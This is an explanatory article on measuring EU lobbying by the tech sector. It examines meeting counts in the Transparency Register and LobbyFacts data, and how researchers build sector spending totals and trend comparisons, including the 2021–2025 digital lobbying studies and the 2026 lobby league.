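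The Parliament's figures also have a break, because its publication rules now cover more people. Transparency International EU's *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in* explains that all MEPs and their assistants must now publish their meetings, whereas previously only MEPs with leading roles on a law or committee had to. Integrity Watch listed 63,518 Parliament meetings from June 2024 to late April 2026, almost as many as in the previous five-year term.

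Over roughly the same period, from December 2024, it recorded 27,523 Commission meetings. 500 organisations accounted for 47 per cent of them, or about 26 meetings each, while the other 16,800 or so registrants averaged less than one. Of the 100 organisations with the most meetings, 84 represented corporate interests.

Some of this concentration is to be expected. More than 4,000 organisations joined the register in 2025 and had less time to hold meetings. Many others may never have asked for one, and a large trade association speaks for members, who then don't need their own meetings. But counting subsidiaries as separate organisations makes access look more widely spread than it is.

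### The Financial Times count

In October 2026 the Financial Times published a count of meetings that combined the Commission and the Parliament. *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026) reports that the count found 302 meetings for Google and its subsidiaries since the June 2024 election, 257 for Apple and 239 for Amazon, each more than any single European company had. The newspaper found errors and gaps in the records, checked some of the material by hand and described its figures as estimates.

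Google's lead over Apple depends partly on counting its subsidiaries' meetings with its own. The lead is 45 meetings, so if the subsidiaries held more than 45 of the 302, Google's own entry would rank below Apple's. A LobbyFacts user who wants a figure for the whole group has to find the subsidiaries' cards and add up the meetings, counting any they attended together only once.

Including the Parliament also changes the ranking. In an earlier count for the first half of 2025, Amazon had the most Commission meetings and Meta had the most meetings with MEPs, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). A LobbyFacts total for Google would differ from 302 because it leaves out the Parliament, goes back to 2014 and covers one registrant.

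Comparisons by nationality depend on where a company registers. Kitson (2026), in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*, cites the trade publication Emerce's analysis of Commission meetings. American companies averaged 5.5 meetings each, 2.3 times the European average of 2.4. Without American groups that register a European address, such as Google, the ratio fell to 1.6.

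### Access and influence

The meeting counts are good evidence of access, meaning which organisations officials made time for, when and on what subject. They don't establish the opening claim of Kitson's article, that American tech companies have more influence in Brussels than European firms. They also don't show who asked for a meeting, because the rules cover invitations from officials as well as requests from lobbyists.

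In the Financial Times figures, WWF and Transport & Environment had 431 and 410 meetings, well ahead of Google, yet Andersen reports that environmental groups struggled to stop several changes to EU climate policy. Transport & Environment also said it had become harder to meet MEPs from the European People's Party, the largest group in the Parliament. A few meetings with the people who hold the deciding votes may have more influence than hundreds with sympathetic people.

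To get closer to measuring influence, a researcher would have to compare what an organisation asked for with what officials later changed, and rule out other reasons for the change. The minutes the Commission has had to publish since 2025 should help with that comparison because they record the positions lobbyists took.

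## How researchers build sector studies, with digital lobbying as the case

A sector study adds up the lobbying costs that every registrant in one industry declares. The register has no category for "tech" or "finance", so researchers have to decide which registrants belong to an industry, and that decision can change the total a great deal. The best-known sector studies are a series on the digital industry by LobbyFacts' two owners. They put the industry's yearly lobbying costs at €97 million in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025.

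To build a sector study, researchers pick a date, export the entries as they stood that day and keep the ones that belong to the sector. They leave out intermediaries, turn each spending band into a single number and add up the numbers. Repeating this with snapshots from an earlier date gives a trend.

The date matters because registrants update their entries at different times of the year. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Big Tech Lobbying* (2020) gives €21 million for five tech giants, but that total combines 2019 figures for four of them with a 2018 figure for Google. More recently, two articles published in the same week about the same Financial Times analysis gave different figures for Google, €4.5 million in Kitson's and €5.5 million to €6 million in Andersen's. According to LobbyControl, Google had raised its declaration by €1 million in the year to May 2026, so the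 lower figure is probably the old one.

### Deciding who belongs

For *The Lobby Network*, Bank, Duffy and colleagues (2021) first used the register's search filters, on 12 April 2021, to find companies and groups tagged with an interest in "Digital economy and society". They got 1,277 results, far too many for a study of the digital industry, because companies in energy, finance, defence and transport also lobby on digital policy. The researchers kept companies that provide hardware, software, telecommunications or information services. They dropped publishers, broadcasters and postal companies. They also dropped banks, investment firms and consultancies, unless these had a special focus on the digital economy, as Accenture did.

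The filter also missed some companies. To find them, the researchers checked a Forbes list of 100 top digital companies and the membership of two international trade associations, and added any that were in the register. They then added the members of five European digital associations, including DigitalEurope, whether or not those members had registered. The final list had 612 companies and associations.

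Many of the 612 contributed nothing to the €97 million. Of these, 84 had no entry in the register and 18 had an entry but no spending figure. The researchers also left out the spending of 69 that operated mainly in other sectors, such as Bosch and Bayer, but still counted them as lobbying on digital policy. The total therefore comes from between 441 and 510 registrants, depending on how much these groups overlap. Those registrants spent an average of between €190,000 and €220,000, compared with about €158,000 if the total is divided by all 612.

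Leaving out Bosch's money seems reasonable, because much of its lobbying has nothing to do with digital policy. But the total includes everything Amazon declares, even if some of that lobbying concerned parcel delivery or customs. Registrants don't divide their spending by topic, so researchers can't separate the digital part from the rest. The €97 million is therefore an estimate of what digital companies spent on all their lobbying, not of what all companies spent on lobbying about digital policy.

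### Turning the list into a total

Bank and colleagues used the lower bound of each band, except for registrants declaring less than €10,000. For those they used €5,000, the middle of the band, because the lower bound is zero. LobbyControl's 2023 update, *Lobbying power of Amazon, Google and Co. continues to grow*, follows the same rule. The 2025 study did too, according to the press account *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*.

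The exception hardly affects the result. Even if a quarter of the 733 registrants in the 2025 study were in the lowest band, they would add less than €1 million to the €151 million. The first two studies mistakenly describe a group of small companies as spending less than €5,000. The method gives everyone in the lowest band exactly €5,000, so the correct figure is probably less than €10,000.

These are the results of the three studies:

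| Study | Companies and associations | Total | Top ten | Top ten's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 612, of which 528 registered | €97 million | €32.75 million | 34% |
| 2023 | 651, of which probably 565 registered | €113 million | €40 million | 35% |
| 2025 | 733 | €151 million | €49 million | 32% |

LobbyControl concluded in 2023 that lobbying power had become even more concentrated among the large corporations. By this measure, the change was under two percentage points, and by 2025 the top ten's share was lower than in 2021. The two top tens also aren't strictly comparable. The 2021 ranking covered only companies, but the 2025 one includes DigitalEurope, as The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report* notes. Amazon is both in the top ten and a member of DigitalEurope, so part of its membership fee may be counted twice.

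*Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) puts Meta first in the 2025 ranking with €10 million, followed by Microsoft and Apple with €7 million each. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that the sector had 890 full-time equivalent lobbyists, up from 699 in 2023, and 437 people with Parliament access passes. The 890 are full-time posts, not people, so these figures don't show what share of lobbyists had passes. The 2021 study gives 1,452 lobbyists, which is probably a count of people, so putting it in a series with 699 and 890 would suggest, probably wrongly, that the industry had halved its lobbying staff by 2023.

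From January to June 2025, Big Tech representatives had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with MEPs (Marinescu, 2025, *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation*), or about three per working day in total. MLex reported that AI was the topic they lobbied on most.

The €151 million is a yearly figure, easily confused with an older cumulative estimate of almost the same size. The campaign group Global Witness used LobbyFacts to estimate that Big Tech companies and their biggest trade associations had spent around €150 million on lobbying since 2010. Calculating such a total requires one figure per registrant for each financial year, not one per snapshot.

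### More registrants or bigger budgets

The total rose by a third between 2023 and 2025. It is unclear how much of that came from more organisations registering, because the sources disagree on how many there were in 2023. LobbyControl's 2023 update gives 651, but the 2025 study, as quoted by Cuba's communications ministry, MINCOM, gives 565 for that year.

The figures 651 and 565 could both be right. They differ by 86, close to the 84 unregistered companies on the 2021 list, so the 651 probably includes unregistered companies that the 565 leaves out. The technology blog Xpert.Digital supports this reading by describing both the 565 and the 733 as organisations in the register.

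If so, the number of registrants grew by 30 per cent in two years, while the average declaration grew by only 3 per cent, from €200,000 to €206,000, which is probably less than inflation. Using 651 by mistake would instead give 13 per cent more organisations and a 19 per cent higher average. The staff figures fit as well, since full-time equivalent lobbyists rose by 27 per cent, so the number per registrant hardly changed.

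The overall average rose by only 3 per cent, but average spending grew faster both in the top ten and among the other spenders. The top ten's average rose by 22.5 per cent, from €4 million to €4.9 million. The others' average rose by about 7 per cent, from €132,000 to €141,000, and their combined spending rose from €73 million to €102 million. The overall average grew more slowly because the number of smaller spenders increased from 555 to 723, while the top ten stayed at ten, so the smaller spenders counted for more in the average.

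About three quarters of the extra €38 million came from outside the top ten. If the 168 additional registrants had each declared the 2023 average for the smaller spenders, they would account for about €22 million of it. Their actual contribution may well be lower, because newcomers are often small and some don't have to report financial figures yet.

Among the top spenders, the growth came from a few companies. Amazon's declared spending rose by more than €4.2 million, and Microsoft's and Meta's by more than €2 million each. But €1.75 million of Amazon's increase followed the complaint about its earlier declarations, so that part may reflect better reporting rather than more lobbying.

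Some of the recent registrants are new to Brussels. When LobbyControl updated the list in 2023, it found many young companies in artificial intelligence, financial technology and digital identification. OpenAI and Anthropic are now among the American companies with the most Commission meetings, according to Kitson.

Others may have lobbied for years and registered only in 2025, when Commission managers had to stop meeting unregistered lobbyists. A company that registered for this reason adds its whole budget to the 2025 total, even if it spent just as much in 2023.

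Most of the increase in digital registrants seems to be part of a general rise in registrations. The whole register grew by about 10 per cent a year from the end of 2022 to May 2026, when Kergueno counted 17,269 registrants, while the number of digital registrants grew by about 13 per cent a year between the 2023 and 2025 studies. The new access rules are a likely cause of much of the increase. Researchers could test this by checking which of the 733 were already in the register in August 2023 and adding up their declarations for both dates. They could also compare the newcomers' registration dates with the change in the rules, although a company could have registered in early 2025 for either reason.

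### The 2026 lobby league

For their 2026 ranking of the biggest spenders across all sectors, the two groups took every company and trade association whose declared lobbying spending stood at €1 million or more on 11 May 2026. They added seven registrants from other categories that appeared to be trade associations and removed 16 implausible entries. The remaining 173 registrants declared a total of €381.75 million.

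They then put each registrant in one sector, using what they call "common sense" when more than one fits. CEFIC, for example, lobbies a lot on energy but is in the chemicals group. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU and the US Chamber of Commerce are in the cross-sector group, so the tech total excludes their €4.5 million, although much of the American pressure on EU rules concerns Big Tech.

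The tech total is €73 million, from 23 registrants. The 2025 study's total is higher, at €151 million, because it covers 733 registrants of all sizes. If the 23 are all among the 733, they account for nearly half the money, and the other 710 declare about €110,000 each on average. These estimates are rough because the two totals are about seven months apart. The earlier league figure for Big Tech, €67 million in Corporate Europe Observatory's *When industry wish-list becomes policy* (2025), also covers only registrants declaring €1 million or more. Comparing the €151 million directly with either league figure would suggest a large rise or fall that never happened.

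Tech spends the most of any sector in the league, but finance is close behind with €66.75 million. The 37 finance registrants average €1.8 million each, against €3.2 million in tech. A cut-off below €1 million could change the order, because the current one excludes more of the spending in sectors with many medium-sized lobby groups.

Tech also had the largest increase in euros since 2020, but not in percentage terms. Its total rose by 58 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for energy and 61 per cent for chemicals and agri-food, according to *Tech giants top lobbying spending* (Pisonero Hernández, 2026). The number of tech registrants at this level did not increase. Amazon, Apple, Meta, Qualcomm and Microsoft together declared €24.25 million more, which was almost all of the group's €26.74 million increase. In the wider industry, by contrast, new registrants probably explain much of the growth.

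### Choosing the 2020 comparison

LobbyControl reports that the €381.75 million is 48.85 per cent more than in 2020. The 2020 figure, about €256.5 million, is what "the very same companies and associations" declared that year, not the total for everyone who declared €1 million or more.

Choosing registrants by their current spending makes growth look faster than it would if the researchers had followed the big spenders of 2020 forward. The list includes organisations that have grown and leaves out those that have shrunk. The International Capital Market Association, a finance group, declared €350,000 in 2020 and €2.5 million in 2026, and its whole increase counts. A company that fell from €1.5 million to €800,000 over the same period would not appear.

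Researchers could instead apply the €1 million cut-off separately in each year, which would change the 2020 total in two ways. It would remove registrants that were below €1 million in 2020, raising the growth rate, and add big spenders that have since fallen below the cut-off or left the register, lowering it.

LobbyControl says that 39 more organisations declare €1 million or more than in 2020. If this means that 39 of the 173 were below that threshold in 2020, they contributed at most €900,000 each to that year's total, or €35.1 million together. Removing that amount would raise the growth rate from 49 to 72 per cent. But if ten organisations that declared €1.5 million each in 2020 have since fallen below the threshold, adding them back to the original total would lower the rate to 41 per cent. We can't know which effect is larger without the full list for 2020.

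The same 173 registrants declared 7.8 per cent more in May 2026 than a year earlier. The total across the published leagues rose by 11.3 per cent, from the €343 million that Corporate Europe Observatory gave for 162 registrants in February 2025. Some of the difference comes from the extra three months between the two leagues, and some from organisations that crossed the €1 million threshold in the meantime.

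### What others need to repeat a study

To check a sector total, a reader needs the date of the data and the registration number of every organisation on the list. A written definition isn't enough, because two careful people could disagree about whether a bank has a "special focus" on the digital economy. The list should also show which organisations count towards the number of lobbyists but not towards the money, as the 69 companies from other sectors did in 2021. The data sheets for the 2026 league include the registrants' figures for all three years and the 16 entries the researchers removed.

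Researchers also have to state which value they use for each band and how they treat missing figures. For a trend, they should state whether they follow the same registrants or select them again at each date, and give any earlier registration numbers for organisations that have re-registered. Another researcher can then redo the calculation from the LobbyFacts snapshots, unless the date falls in the archive's 2021–22 gap.

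The individual figures are worth publishing too, because people make mistakes when they copy them. Facebook's 2021 spending is €5.5 million in the ranking by Bank and colleagues, €5.55 million in their summary and €5.75 million in LobbyControl's 2023 update. The archive can show which band Facebook declared, but only the researchers' spreadsheet can show which of the three figures they included in the €97 million.
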